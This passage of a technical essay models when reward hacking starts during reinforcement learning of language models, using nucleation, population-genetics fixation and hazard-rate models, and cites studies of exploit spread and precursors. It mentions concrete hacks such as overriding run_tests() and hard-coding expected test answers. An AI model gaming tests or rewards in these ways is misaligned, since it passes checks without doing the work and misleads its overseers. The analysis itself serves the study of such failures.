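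With 50 related prompts and $u = 4w$, the critical size is 10. Suppose that before any spread, the policy hacks on each prompt 2% of the time, independently. At a given moment, it has about a 5 in 100 million chance of hacking on at least 10 prompts. If $u = 9w$, the critical size falls to 5 and the chance of reaching it rises to about 0.3%, roughly 60,000 times as high (own calculations). A modest change in the strength of the honest competition could therefore decide whether the hack ever takes hold.

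The rule's weak point is $w$, because honest success doesn't automatically discourage a hack. In the two-action model, the average update never makes a fully rewarded hack less likely, and a group of rollouts that are all honest and correct produces no update. Something else has to make the hack less likely. For instance, a hack that works on some prompts may fail when the policy tries it on others, and those failures score below the honest attempts. Learning an honest method could also weaken the hack through the shared weights.

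### A proposed rate law for circuits

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, July 2026), a single-author preprint, is the most direct attempt to apply nucleation to language models. It studies how capabilities appear when a model learns to predict the next token of a text. None of its experiments involve reinforcement learning or reward hacks, but they are relevant because they time a sudden change in training and vary the conditions one by one.

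In Dong's account, a capability needs a circuit, which is a set of parts of the network that only work together. The circuit forms when all the missing parts happen to line up at once:

$$\text{rate} = N \times \nu \times \sigma(c) \times e^{-\beta K} - D.$$

$N$ is the number of places in the network where the circuit could form, and $\nu$ is the frequency of attempts. $K$ is the number of missing parts, each of which makes success rarer by a factor of $e^{\beta}$. $D$ is the rate at which training destroys unfinished circuits. The drive $\sigma(c)$ depends on the share $c$ of training text that rewards the capability, and is zero when $c$ is below some floor.

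#### The floor

Dong's main test case was the ability to continue a repeated sequence, trained by mixing repeated passages into ordinary text. The ability appeared in all 10 runs in which Dong raised the share of repeated passages above the floor partway through training. In a separate series with a 70-million-parameter model, it appeared in none of the 12 runs with a share of up to 26%, and in 4 of 5 runs at 28%. Making the batches eight times as large didn't help at a share of 20%.

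Dong then tested what creates a floor by diluting an artificial task with different kinds of material. Random tokens produced no floor, and neither did a competing skill that the model soon mastered. A floor appeared only with a family of 24 competing skills, which always left the model something else to learn. By analogy, honest learning might hold back a hack only while the model still has something honest to learn. This might also explain the "silver" runs.

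The analogy is weak here because Dong chose the share of useful text, whereas in reinforcement learning the share of hacks in the training data rises as the hack spreads.

#### Missing parts

To test the role of $K$, Dong trained small networks to determine whether the number of ones among a few marked bits was odd or even. Knowing only some of the bits doesn't help, so an incomplete circuit earns no reward. The networks first learned some of the parts and then had to complete the circuit. With three parts missing, the median waits were 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps for circuits of three, four and five parts. The wait thus seems to depend on the number of missing parts, not the size of the circuit. But all three 95% intervals include the whole range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so a twofold difference could easily go unnoticed.

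If the same holds for hacks, a model could find a complicated exploit quickly when it already knows most of the parts. The override of `run_tests()` would be an extreme case, since the model lacks almost none of them. In the artificial task, each missing part multiplied the wait by more than 11. For real language models, Dong estimates $\beta \approx 0.23$, so a missing part would lengthen the wait by only about 26% (own calculation). Much of the evidence for a high barrier thus comes from tasks that reward only the full solution.

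#### Timing and temperature

Dong also used the arrival of one part to predict the arrival of the whole circuit. In five models, the ability to continue sequences took about 1.24 times as many training steps to appear as a simpler component that looks back at the previous token. In six other models, this ratio predicted when the ability would appear with a median error of 5%. That is impressive, but five of the six were close relatives of the models used for fitting. The result also isn't especially good evidence for nucleation. If the remaining wait after the first component were memoryless, the median error should be about 13% (own calculation). The smaller error looks more like a regular delay, though six models are too few to settle the point.

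Repeated runs of a small network produced both patterns. With 60 random seeds per setting, the waits were nearly fixed for easy circuits, with a CV of 0.07, and close to memoryless for hard ones. The wait for hard circuits also shortened as the network gained more attention heads, the units where a circuit can form, much as a larger volume shortens the wait for a first crystal. Dong later found that the networks had solved the hard task by a shortcut with fewer parts, and withdrew an estimate of how much difficulty each part adds, which relied on the original count. The measured shape of the waiting-time distributions doesn't rely on that count.

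Dong's test for a temperature requires noise of equal strength in every direction and at all values of the weights. Dong checked six candidates from ordinary training, including batch noise, the learning rate and dropout, and none qualified. Anyone who uses the rate law therefore has to measure $\beta$ rather than calculate it as an energy divided by a temperature.

Deriving the law as a nucleation rate also requires an assumption, called "mixing", that Dong states openly but can't prove for this kind of network. Mixing means that before the circuit forms, the weights move through nearby values fast enough that their position stops depending on where they started. Mixing produces memoryless waits, so the results for hard circuits are compatible with it, but they don't establish it because other processes produce memoryless waits too.

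### Shared weights have no neighbourhood

A crystal seed is small because it touches only the molecules around it. Prompts have no such local arrangement, because training on any of them updates the same weights. An update on one problem can therefore change the policy on every other problem at once.

An Ising magnet in which every spin interacts equally with every other shows what this does to the critical size. With $N$ spins and a total coupling of $J$ per spin, flipping $n$ of them costs $2Jn(1-n/N)$ and gains $2hn$. The critical seed and the barrier are then (own calculation)

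$$n^* = \frac{N}{2}\left(1-\frac{h}{J}\right), \qquad \Delta E^* = \frac{N(J-h)^2}{2J}.$$

Both grow in proportion to the size of the system. At $h = 0.5J$, a quarter of all spins must flip before further flips lower the energy. In simulations of networks with irregular or random connections, Chen and colleagues also found that the critical seed grew in proportion to the network's size, while the nucleation rate fell exponentially with it.

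The toy rule has the same problem. If all 992 problems of the running example form a single group with $u = 4w$, the policy has to hack on 199 of them by chance, which has a probability of around $10^{-130}$ (own calculation). A shared policy with a surface-like penalty would practically never start hacking this way. The real runs started hacking within 100 steps, so either the penalty is close to zero or the hack spreads within much smaller groups.

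Groups of similar prompts could restore some of the local structure. *Nucleation pathways on complex networks* (2012) describes earlier simulations of modular networks, in which nucleation happened in two steps when the modules were clearly separate and in one step otherwise. In training, a hack could take over one type of problem first and reach the others after a pause, so the overall hacking rate would rise in steps.

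The running example gives little reason to expect a critical seed. Every prompt names the same function, so an override that works on one problem works on nearly all of them, and there is no border where a half-learned hack loses reward. The problems also come up too rarely to act as separate sites where seeds repeatedly form and dissolve. In the 64 by 64 magnet, each spin had about 2,000 chances to flip before a critical seed formed, whereas the average problem comes up less than twice in the first 100 steps.

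Nucleation is a better candidate model for hacks that depend on the details of a problem, such as exploiting a weakness in one type of test. A policy that tries such a hack on other problems will often fail and lose reward. This would create a surface penalty, as long as the policy can't easily tell which problems have the weakness.

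## Does a hack spread like a beneficial mutation?

A crystal smaller than its critical size tends to melt. A beneficial mutation has no such threshold, because it is an advantage from the first copy, but it can still disappear by chance while only a few individuals carry it. Origin-fixation models therefore calculate a rate of evolution by multiplying how often beneficial mutations arise by the probability that each one survives this early phase. In reinforcement learning, sampling a hack corresponds to a mutation, and the hack taking over the policy corresponds to fixation, when every individual carries the mutation.

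### The chance of surviving the first generations

Take a population of $N$ individuals with one copy of each gene, such as bacteria. If each newborn acquires the useful mutation with probability $\mu$, then $N\mu$ new copies arise per generation. If each new copy has a probability $\pi$ of reaching fixation, successful mutations arise at the rate

$$k = N\mu \times \pi.$$

$\pi$ is usually calculated with the Wright–Fisher model, which *The speed of evolution in large asexual populations* (Park, Simon and Krug, 2009) describes as a process in which children choose their parents. A new generation of $N$ individuals replaces the old one all at once, and each new individual picks a parent at random. A carrier of the mutation is $1+s$ times as likely to be picked as a non-carrier. Here $s$ is the selection coefficient, so $s = 0.05$ means that carriers have 5% more offspring on average.

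Haldane found $\pi$ in 1927 by following the descendants of a single carrier. While carriers are rare, the number of offspring of each one has a Poisson distribution with mean $1+s$. Even with a 5% advantage, a carrier has no offspring at all with probability $e^{-1.05}$, or 35%. The whole lineage dies out only if the lineage of every offspring dies out. Averaging over the number of offspring gives the equation that de Oliveira and Campos, in *Dynamics of fixation of advantageous mutations*, take from Haldane:

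$$1-\pi = e^{-(1+s)\pi}.$$

For small $s$, expanding the exponential to second order gives $\pi \approx 2s$. A mutation with a 5% advantage therefore has roughly a 10% chance of taking over (the exact solution is 9.4%), so most such mutations disappear even though they are useful.

Motoo Kimura later derived an approximation that also covers small populations and harmful mutations:

$$\pi = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}.$$

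The fixation probability of a beneficial mutation in a large population is again about $2s$. For a neutral mutation it is $1/N$, since every individual is equally likely to be the ancestor of the future population. For a harmful mutation with $s = -0.05$ and $N = 256$, it is about one in a trillion (own calculation).

The factor of 2 in Haldane's result depends on how much the number of offspring varies. *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment* (González Casanova, Kurt and colleagues, 2015) models an experiment that has followed twelve populations of *E. coli* for more than 60,000 generations. In the model, bacteria split in two at random times, and a random sample of them starts the next day's population. The number of descendants varies about twice as much as in the Wright–Fisher model, and the fixation probability is close to $s$ instead of $2s$. Applying Haldane's result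 to another process therefore requires knowing how much the number of descendants varies in that process.

### Why the model appeared only in 1969

Haldane, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright had all published formulas for the fixation probability by 1931. Multiplying one of them by the supply of mutations to get a substitution rate is trivial, but McCandlish and Stoltzfus (2014), in *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*, know of no model before 1969 that uses this method. Wright obtained the same rate in 1938 by a different, longer derivation, and none of the 51 papers they found citing his article up to 1985 cites it for this result.

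In 1969, Jack King and Thomas Jukes stated the argument explicitly, as did Kimura and Takeo Maruyama in a separate paper. King and Jukes used it to argue that most changes in proteins are neutral. For neutral mutations the rate is $N\mu \times 1/N = \mu$. This doesn't depend on population size, which would explain why proteins seemed to change at a steady pace. John Gillespie extended the approach in 1983 to a series of beneficial mutations at a single gene. Researchers in other areas then independently derived versions with neutral or harmful mutations at least seven times within about a decade.

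According to McCandlish and Stoltzfus, the founders of the field saw little need for such a model because they believed that natural selection mostly works on variation a population already has, so it seldom has to wait for a new mutation. With reward hacks, too, training may have to wait for a successful hack to appear, or it may steadily amplify one that the model already produces occasionally.

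### From the rate to an onset time

If successful mutations are rare and independent, the wait for the first one is exponential with mean

$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{1}{2N\mu s}.$$

González Casanova and colleagues prove a version of this for their model of the Lenski experiment. Successful mutations arrive at random times and at a constant average rate if the daily supply of mutations shrinks faster than the cube of their advantage as the population size increases.

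After the wait, the mutation sweeps through the population. Its odds, meaning carriers divided by non-carriers, grow by a factor of $1+s$ per generation. Going from one carrier to one remaining non-carrier multiplies the odds by about $N^2$, which takes roughly

$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

generations. This overestimates the time somewhat, because the lineages that survive tend to be those that grew unusually fast at first. Park and colleagues explain that a surviving lineage grows as if it had started with $1/(2s)$ carriers, which is also roughly the number at which chance stops being a serious threat. With a 5% advantage, that is ten carriers. In Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber (2008), *The pattern of genetic hitchhiking under recurrent mutation*, the average sweep takes $2[\ln(2Ns) + 0.58]/s$ generations, and its length varies only by an amount of order $1/s$.

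The simplest way to apply this model to a hack is to replace $N$ with the number of rollouts per step, $\mu$ with the base rate, and a generation with a training step. The table assumes 256 rollouts per step and a 10% chance of establishment, so $s = 0.05$ (own calculations).

| | Base rate of one in a million | Base rate of 0.09% |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks per step | 0.00026 | 0.23 |
| Mean wait for a hack that takes over | 39,000 steps | 43 steps |
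| Full sweep, simple formula | 222 steps | 222 steps |
| Full sweep, Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber | 153 steps | 153 steps |
| Sweep to one half of rollouts | 76 steps | 76 steps |

At a base rate of one in a million, the mean wait of 39,000 steps is ten times the mean discovery time, because nine out of ten discoveries are lost. Onset times would be almost memoryless, with a coefficient of variation close to 1. Only about one run in 300 would reach one half within 200 steps (own calculation). At a base rate of 0.09%, the wait is shorter than the sweep, which is a problem for the model.

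### When mutations overlap

The model treats each mutation as if it had the population to itself. This requires sweeps to be much shorter than the waits between them. Dividing the length of a sweep by the mean wait gives $4N\mu\ln N$. The advantage $s$ cancels out, because a stronger advantage shortens both in the same proportion. Park and colleagues therefore state the condition as

$$N\mu \ln N \ll 1.$$

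With 256 rollouts per step, the left side is 0.0014 at a base rate of one in a million and 1.3 at 0.09% (own calculation). The running example fails the test. About five more hacks that could have taken over would arise during a single sweep, so the mean wait of 43 steps is unreliable.

Copies of the same mutation don't compete, and their numbers add up. Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber describe the supply of new copies by $\theta = 2N\mu$. When $\theta$ is below about 0.01, nearly all carriers at the end of a sweep descend from one original mutation. According to *Polygenic adaptation*, several origins start to matter above about 0.1. When $\theta$ is 1 or more, new copies arise so often that the mutation never disappears after the start, and there is no separate waiting phase. In the running example, $\theta$ is 0.46.

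The same equations also give the spread of onset times. While the mutation is still rare, its later abundance is proportional to a gamma-distributed random number with shape $\theta$. This leads to

$$\text{mean } t_{50} = \frac{\ln(2Ns) - \psi(\theta)}{s}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{\sqrt{\psi'(\theta)}}{s},$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and $\psi'$ is its slope (own derivation). With $s = 0.05$:

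| Base rate | Rollouts per step | θ | Mean onset (steps) | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 256 | 0.0005 | 39,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 256 | 0.05 | 465 | 0.84 |
| 0.09% | 256 | 0.46 | 108 | 0.44 |
| 0.09% | 2,560 | 4.6 | 83 | 0.12 |
| 0.09% | 25,600 | 46 | 81 | 0.04 |

The time to onset becomes nearly deterministic when mutations are plentiful. Rare early chance events largely determine it in the top row but average out in the bottom row, where more rollouts hardly shorten it.

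The predicted onset times for the running example still vary too much. Only about 22% of them fall between steps 80 and 100, where the observed runs crossed over. Changing $s$ doesn't help much, since the CV stays between 0.35 and 0.5 for any advantage from 3% to 20% (own calculations). The timing of real hacks seems to be more regular than that of a mutation with the same supply.

Different mutations do compete. Bacteria don't mix their genes through sex, so two useful mutations in separate individuals can't combine, and De Oliveira and Campos note that only one of the competitors eventually survives. This process is called clonal interference. Park and colleagues simulated it with a mutation rate of one in a million and an average advantage of 2%. In a population of 10,000, one mutation swept through at a time. In populations of 100,000 (where $N\mu\ln N$ is about 1.15) or more, several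 lineages were visibly growing at once. The speed of evolution is proportional to $N$ while mutations are rare, but with interference it grows roughly as $\ln N$, so a larger population gains much less from its extra mutations.

A large supply of mutations can also help when they are useful only in combination. *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation* examines a variant of the fruit fly gene *Ace* that combines three mutations. In simulations with $\theta$ around 1 per site, this variant usually evolved without versions carrying only one or two of the mutations ever taking over. The population could thus cross a fitness valley, the genetic counterpart of a barrier. Hacks with several parts might spread in a similar way. If a batch is large enough to contain the complete hack by chance, the policy doesn't first have to adopt an incomplete version that scores badly.

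### Sampling noise in GRPO as genetic drift

The growth laws for GRPO describe an average over all the groups the policy might sample. Rad and colleagues compare deviations from this average to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is from one generation to the next.

Suppose the policy produces the hack with probability $p$. Among $G$ independent rollouts, the share of hacks varies around $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/G$. A Wright–Fisher population of size $G$ has the same variance after one generation. Rad and colleagues therefore add a noise term of this shape to the average growth $\dot p$. For two actions, it becomes

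$$dp = \dot p\,dt + \eta\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{G}}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;dW,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\nu$ is a constant that sets the speed of the diffusion, and $dW$ is a random kick, as in Kramers' problem. The noise is proportional to the learning rate and to $1/\sqrt G$, so a group four times as large halves it. It remains even if the grader never makes a mistake.

The derivation assumes that rollouts are independent samples from the same policy, and that individual kicks are small and frequent enough to be treated as continuous noise. Rad and colleagues also argue that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the noise strength only by a factor of order one. They take the diffusion equation from earlier work by Dang and colleagues.

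This equation has a problem for rare hacks. The variance $p(1-p)/G$ belongs to the push on the policy's scores, and near $p = 0$, where the softmax is almost flat, such a push changes the probability by very little. The two-action model allows a direct check. When $pG$ is well below 1, a group contains one hack with probability of about $Gp$ and then raises the log-odds by about $\eta/\sqrt G$. The variance per step is therefore

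$$Gp \times \frac{\eta^2}{G} = \eta^2 p,$$

and the group size cancels out (own calculation). A larger group contains a hack more often, but each rollout in it carries less weight. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts doesn't halve this noise, although it does double the average push, so the noise matters less in comparison.

At the running example's base rate, with groups of 16 and $\nu = 1$, the drift equation gives a typical relative change in $p$ of about $8\eta$. The two-action model gives $0.03\eta$, nearly 300 times less (own calculation). The dependence on $p$ is also reversed. In a real population, a gene's relative fluctuations are about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so they are largest for the rarest genes, which is why chance so often eliminates a new mutation. For a hack, they are about $\eta\sqrt p$, so sampling noise in the hack itself tends to leave a rare hack roughly where it is.

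### Rollouts leave no offspring

A mutation persists because its carriers pass copies of it to their offspring. A rollout has no offspring and affects later rollouts only through the small change the optimizer makes to the shared weights, which generate the entire next batch. The closest equivalent to offspring is the number of additional hacks this change later causes.

Both that number and the chance of establishment depend on the base rate. At one hack per million rollouts, the next hack takes 3,900 steps on average. Even if a single update made the hack ten times as likely on every problem, the average wait would be 390 steps (own calculation), and updates on other behaviour could cancel the gain long before then. At a base rate of 0.09%, the next hack comes within about five steps, when most of the gain probably remains. The example's fixed 10% chance of establishment in both columns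 is therefore doubtful. If rarer hacks become established less often, the wait for one to become established grows faster than $1/p_0$.

Haldane's formula also assumes a constant advantage, which GRPO doesn't provide. In the Wright–Fisher model, each carrier has the same average advantage however rare the mutation is. With small groups, GRPO changes the log-odds of hacking in proportion to the hacking rate $p$, so the counterpart of $s$ is ten times as large at a hacking rate of 0.9% as at 0.09%. The 10% in the example is an assumption that doesn't follow from the training algorithm.

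#### A hack is never completely lost

A mutation that goes extinct is gone until the same mutation happens again. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so an "extinct" hack has only returned to a low probability. A sampler that cuts off the least likely tokens could keep the hack from coming up for a while, but the weights would still contain it.

Genetic drift better describes models that train on their own output. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, compare this loop to the Wright–Fisher model. In their simplified account, a language model learns word frequencies from a finite text and then writes the text for the next round. Any word missing from one round has a frequency of zero in the next, so variants disappear. Reinforcement learning updates the existing weights instead of re-estimating all the frequencies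 from the latest batch, so a hack doesn't disappear just because one batch lacks it.

#### One update changes many prompts

A new mutation starts in one individual, but an update after a single hack can make the same hack more likely on hundreds of other problems. Kimura's formula has a more general form for a variant that begins at any frequency $x_0$:

$$\pi(x_0) = \frac{1-e^{-2Nsx_0}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}.$$

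A mutation with a 5% advantage in a population of 256 has a 9.5% chance of taking over if it starts as one copy and a 63% chance if it starts as ten (own calculation). If one update has a similar effect to adding several copies at once, a hack's chance of becoming established is higher than Haldane's $2s$ for a single copy.

*How individuals change language* applies this formula to innovations in speech. A new form begins with one speaker who uses it only some of the time, so its initial frequency is lower than if that speaker always used it. A policy also produces a hack in only some rollouts, so this starting point resembles a policy more closely than a gene does. But the speakers in that model influence each other one at a time, whereas all rollouts share the same weights.

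### Hacks that exist before training

A hack with a measurable base rate resembles what geneticists call standing variation, variants that were already present when a change in conditions made them useful. Joachim Hermisson and Pleuni Pennings published a theory of this case in 2005. Adaptation is faster because no new mutation has to arise first, and several existing copies of a variant may spread together.

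The number of copies present at the start is a matter of chance. It depends on how often the mutation arose earlier and on whether it was harmful at the time. If each carrier previously had a disadvantage $s_d$ and now has an advantage $s$, the probability that the existing copies take over is approximately

$$P = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{2Ns}{2Ns_d + 1}\right)^{-\theta}$$

for a population with one copy of each gene. With $N = 256$, $s = 0.05$ and no earlier disadvantage, this is 78% at the running example's $\theta$ of 0.46, compared with 0.17% at a base rate of one in a million. An earlier disadvantage of 5% would lower the 78% to 27% (own calculations). The supply of mutations thus matters more here than their earlier cost.

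*The clarifying role of time series data* reaches a similar conclusion about drug resistance in HIV. A resistance mutation is reliably present before treatment only if $\theta$ is high, and in that case it would probably also arise several times after treatment begins. If the mutation has a very strong advantage, resistance spreads within 30 generations in 93% of cases when $\theta$ is 0.1, but in less than half when $\theta$ is below 0.025. Likewise, if hacks arose too rarely, many training runs would be censored because they ended before a hack had spread.

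Biologists have found signs of standing variation in different species. *Standing genetic variation fuels rapid evolution of herbicide resistance in blackgrass* uses Hermisson and Pennings's equations to separate older resistance mutations from new ones in a weed that farmers had sprayed for about 30 generations. *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome* reports that most of its candidate sweeps look like selection on older variants. This suggests that human adaptation often didn't have to wait for a new mutation, even though the effective human population size was small.

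A language model's base rate of hacking can be treated as a mutation rate, where each hack is a new event, or as a starting frequency, where the policy is the population and already contains the hack. The two treatments lead to different predictions. If it is a starting frequency, the policy gives the hack an exact probability $p_0$ instead of a random number of copies, so every run starts from the same point. With a constant advantage $s$, the hack follows the replicator law and reaches a probability of one half after $\ln(1/p_0)/s$ steps, and this time varies between runs only because of sampling noise.

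| | Base rate as a mutation rate | Base rate as a starting frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Hack becomes 100 times rarer | Wait for a successful hack becomes 100 times as long | Onset comes $4.6/s$ steps later |
| Twice as many rollouts per step | Wait is halved | Onset hardly changes |
| CV of onset times | Close to 1 if hacks are rare | Close to 0 |

The starting-frequency version fits the running example better, because discovery comes early and the onsets fall within a narrow range. But it is incomplete, because a hack's advantage under GRPO isn't constant.

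If the policy starts with a one-in-a-million chance of producing the hack, a typical run goes thousands of steps without sampling it. The average push toward the hack describes such a run badly, because for most of that time there is no push. Origin-fixation models describe it better because they include a random wait for a mutation, and the hack's base rate acts like the mutation rate. The fixation probability would still have to be measured in experiments, since neither Haldane's formula nor Kimura's applies to shared weights.

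## What if the odds change during training, or there are many exploits?

A policy learns during training, so its chance of hacking at step 300 may be very different from its chance at step 1. A large training environment also probably has more than one flaw. The simplest models of a rare event assume instead that the policy has the same small chance of hacking at every step and that there is only one hack to find.

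### When the hazard grows

Suppose the hazard starts at $h_0$ and grows exponentially at a rate $g$ per step, so that $h(t) = h_0e^{gt}$. Adding up the hazard until step $t$ gives the probability that a run is still waiting:

$$S(t) = \exp\left[-\int_0^t h_0e^{gu}\,du\right] = \exp\left[-\frac{h_0}{g}\left(e^{gt}-1\right)\right].$$

Setting $S(t)$ to one half and solving for $t$ gives the median:

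$$t_{\text{median}} = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{g\ln 2}{h_0}\right).$$

This is the Gompertz law. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz found in 1825 that human death rates follow it after about age 25 (*A simple derivation of the Gompertz law for human mortality*). The table shows how a hazard that starts at 0.0001 per step changes under this law (own calculations).

| Growth rate $g$ | 5% of runs by step | Median | 95% by step | CV |
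|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant hazard) | 513 | 6,931 | 29,957 | 1.0 |
| 0.005 | 254 | 715 | 1,003 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 121 | 247 | 320 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 66 | 117 | 146 | 0.22 |

If the hazard grows by just 2% per step, the median wait falls from about 6,900 steps to 247, and the wait becomes much more regular. When $h_0$ is far below $g$, the standard deviation is about $1.28/g$ steps, whatever the starting hazard. Making the hack ten times rarer at the start delays the median by about $2.3/g$ steps, or 115 steps at $g = 0.02$, and hardly changes the spread. Rarer hacks would therefore have onset times that vary less relative to their mean, whereas under a constant hazard the CV stays near 1 however rare the hack is.

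#### Where the growth could come from

The derivation for human mortality assumes that an abnormal cell becomes dangerous only if it avoids every patrolling immune cell for some time. If the expected number of encounters in that time is $N_0$, the chance of avoiding them all is $e^{-N_0}$, which grows exponentially with age if $N_0$ falls by the same amount each year. Similarly, under a softmax, the probability of a rare hack and the hazard of discovering it both grow exponentially if general training adds a fixed amount to the hack's log-odds at each step.

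EleutherAI observed roughly similar growth when it fine-tuned a model on worked examples of exploits and tested it on other types of exploit. The share of test attempts with an exploit rose from 0.3% at checkpoint 6 to 1.1% at checkpoint 25 and 6.6% at checkpoint 44, a relative increase of about 8% per checkpoint number (own calculation). But the model saw new examples of exploits at every step, which doesn't happen in reinforcement learning.

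In the running example, a rising hazard of onset would have to reflect what happened after discovery. To put 90% of onsets between steps 80 and 100, the hazard of onset would have to double every 3.5 steps, starting from about 2 in a billion (own calculation). The hazard of discovery can't have started that low, because each step had a 21% chance of containing a hack from the beginning.

*Critical dynamics of gene networks is a mechanism behind ageing* (2015) models ageing as the growth of small random disturbances in an unstable gene network, and derives a rising hazard from that growth. If a disturbance grows at a rate $\alpha$, early noise sets its effective starting size, and it reaches a distant threshold after about $\ln\Lambda/\alpha$ steps, where $\Lambda$ is the ratio of the threshold to the typical early noise. Arrival times spread over a range of about $1/\alpha$, and the hazard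 rises exponentially near the middle of that range. A hack that grows steadily from a noisy start could therefore produce Gompertz-like onset times even if it never became easier to discover.

#### Honest learning can lower the hazard

As a model gets better at programming, its honest solutions earn more reward, so each hack has a smaller advantage. In a large group where a share $s$ of rollouts earns the full reward, a rare hack has an advantage of about $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$. If training raises honest success from 20% to 80%, this advantage falls from 2 to 0.5, so each sampled hack is reinforced only a quarter as strongly (own calculation).

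If this effect is stronger, $g$ is negative and the total hazard stays finite even if training never ends. The share of runs that never hack is then $e^{-h_0/|g|}$. If the hazard starts at 1% per step and shrinks by 2% per step, about 61% of runs would never hack, whereas more than 99% would hack within 500 steps if the hazard stayed at 1% (own calculation).

The hazard may also rise again once honest work stops improving. Prime Intellect gave a model a hidden reward for using the word "silver" and added a rule that answers must not contain the letter "v". The rule should have discouraged the hack, but the model hacked more. Prime Intellect attributes this to the rule limiting how much visible reward the model could gain, which left the hidden reward as the main thing to improve.

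### A thousand loopholes

Now suppose the hazard is constant but there are many exploits. If exploit $i$ has a hazard $\lambda_i$ and the exploits are independent, the chance that none has appeared by step $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_i e^{-\lambda_it} = e^{-\Lambda t}, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_i\lambda_i.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the total hazard and is unrelated to the ratio above. The wait for the earliest exploit is again exponential, with mean $1/\Lambda$, and exploit $i$ comes first with probability $\lambda_i/\Lambda$.

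If there are 1,000 loopholes and the policy finds each one once in ten million rollouts on average, then at 256 rollouts per step the total hazard is $1{,}000 \times 10^{-7} \times 256 = 0.0256$ per step. The policy would find its first loophole after about 39 steps on average, whereas finding one particular loophole would take about 39,000. Testing for each exploit separately could therefore turn up nothing in a million samples per exploit, even though the policy would find one of them almost immediately in training.

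We can predict the average wait here, but not which exploit a run will find first. Each loophole has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first, so two runs of the same recipe would almost never start with the same one. The exact step is also random: 5% of runs would make their first discovery within two steps, and another 5% only after step 117. But if each hack then takes 200 steps to spread, the onset times have a CV of only 0.16 (own calculations), so repeated runs could start hacking at similar times through different exploits.

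If the hazards are constant, the wait for the first discovery is inversely proportional to the number of open loopholes. Closing 900 of 1,000 loopholes raises the median wait from 27 steps to 271. If every hazard grows by 2% per step, closing the same 900 raises the median only from 22 steps to 93, because the growing hazards of the remaining loopholes increasingly make up for the closed ones (own calculations).

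#### Exploits affect one another

The sum of hazards is correct only if finding one exploit doesn't change the odds of finding another. EleutherAI found that fine-tuning GPT-OSS models on some exploits made them hack significantly more on types they hadn't trained on, but that Qwen models did this only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. For a model that generalizes like GPT-OSS, the first discovery could raise the hazard of every other exploit.

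Some exploits may also come within reach later than others. In EleutherAI's study with checkpoints, four types of exploit, generally the more complicated ones, never appeared before checkpoint 25. The total hazard can therefore grow as the model becomes able to use more of the exploits.

A policy that already hacks can also switch between exploits. Beigi and colleagues took a checkpoint from about step 180, where 40% of rollouts contained a hack, and closed two of the three loopholes in the tests. Sixty steps later, the policy used the remaining loophole in 49 to 61% of rollouts, depending on which one they left open.

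#### The first exploit may not win

An exploit that the policy finds early can still disappear or spread slowly. As in the origin-fixation models, exploit $i$ becomes established at a rate of $\lambda_i\pi_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the rate of discovery and $\pi_i$ is the chance that each discovery becomes established. Suppose exploit A appears once in 10,000 rollouts and becomes established 1% of the time, while exploit B appears once in 100,000 rollouts and becomes established half the time. The policy finds A first in 91% of runs, but B becomes established first in 83% (own calculation).

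Deng and colleagues saw a rare behaviour become common in a second environment, where the prompt shows a few example tests and passing them earns full reward. Many early rollouts passed these tests with code that was wrong in other cases. Far fewer hard-coded the expected answers, but hard-coding eventually dominated, probably because it works on almost any problem with visible examples, whereas a flawed algorithm passes only by luck.

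When exploits bring equal reward and are equally easy to use, the most common one should have the advantage. Prime Intellect's first experiment with forest stories rewarded several words in the same run, and the words most closely associated with ancient forests spread fastest.

### Progress that the hack rate doesn't show

A hazard can also rise because training makes progress that isn't yet visible in behaviour. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied this with the same kind of odd-or-even task that Dong used, except that the networks had to learn which bits mattered. Their error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell abruptly.

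None of a million trials succeeded almost immediately. Some would have if the networks had been searching at random, because the chance of success would have been the same at every step. The time to success depended mostly on the initial weights and much less on the training examples that followed. Beyond a certain size, wider networks also stopped getting faster, whereas a random search should speed up in proportion to the number of parallel attempts. The largest change in any weight since the start grew steadily during the plateau. These results are a precedent for hidden progress, but they come from small supervised networks and so are not evidence about reward hacks.

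#### A learned precursor to hacking

Beigi and colleagues looked for hidden progress in reinforcement learning itself. They call the precursor Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation, or PRIME, and divide it into three abilities:

- judging whether a solution really solves the task,
- predicting whether the flawed tests will accept it,
- explaining how a wrong solution could pass.

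The researchers measured these abilities in three ways. Two other language models read the policy's reasoning during training and scored it from 0 to 5 for each ability. Separately, the researchers showed each checkpoint a fixed set of tasks and solutions, asked one question per ability, and had the same two models score the answers. They also looked for directions in the network's activations that corresponded to high scores. In 94% of cases, the two scoring models agreed on whether an answer scored at least 4, and their average matched human labels in 92%.

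The researchers learned more from asking direct questions than from reading the reasoning. About a third of the exploit explanations they could elicit by asking never appeared in the reasoning during training.

| Event | Direct questions | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | step 27 | step 22 |
| Predicting the tests | step 47 | step 43 |
| Explaining exploits | step 103 | step 96 |
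| Sustained hacking | step 164 | |

Stages like these would produce a rising hazard even if each stage were memoryless. The gaps between the events in the direct-question column are 27, 20, 56 and 61 steps. If these were the means of four independent exponential waits, the total wait would average 164 steps with a CV of 0.54, and the hazard would rise from zero towards about 1.6% per step (own calculation). The hack rate alone would show a long quiet period, but an observer who could see the stages would expect to wait 61 more steps once the model could explain exploits.

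#### How well the precursor forecasts hacking

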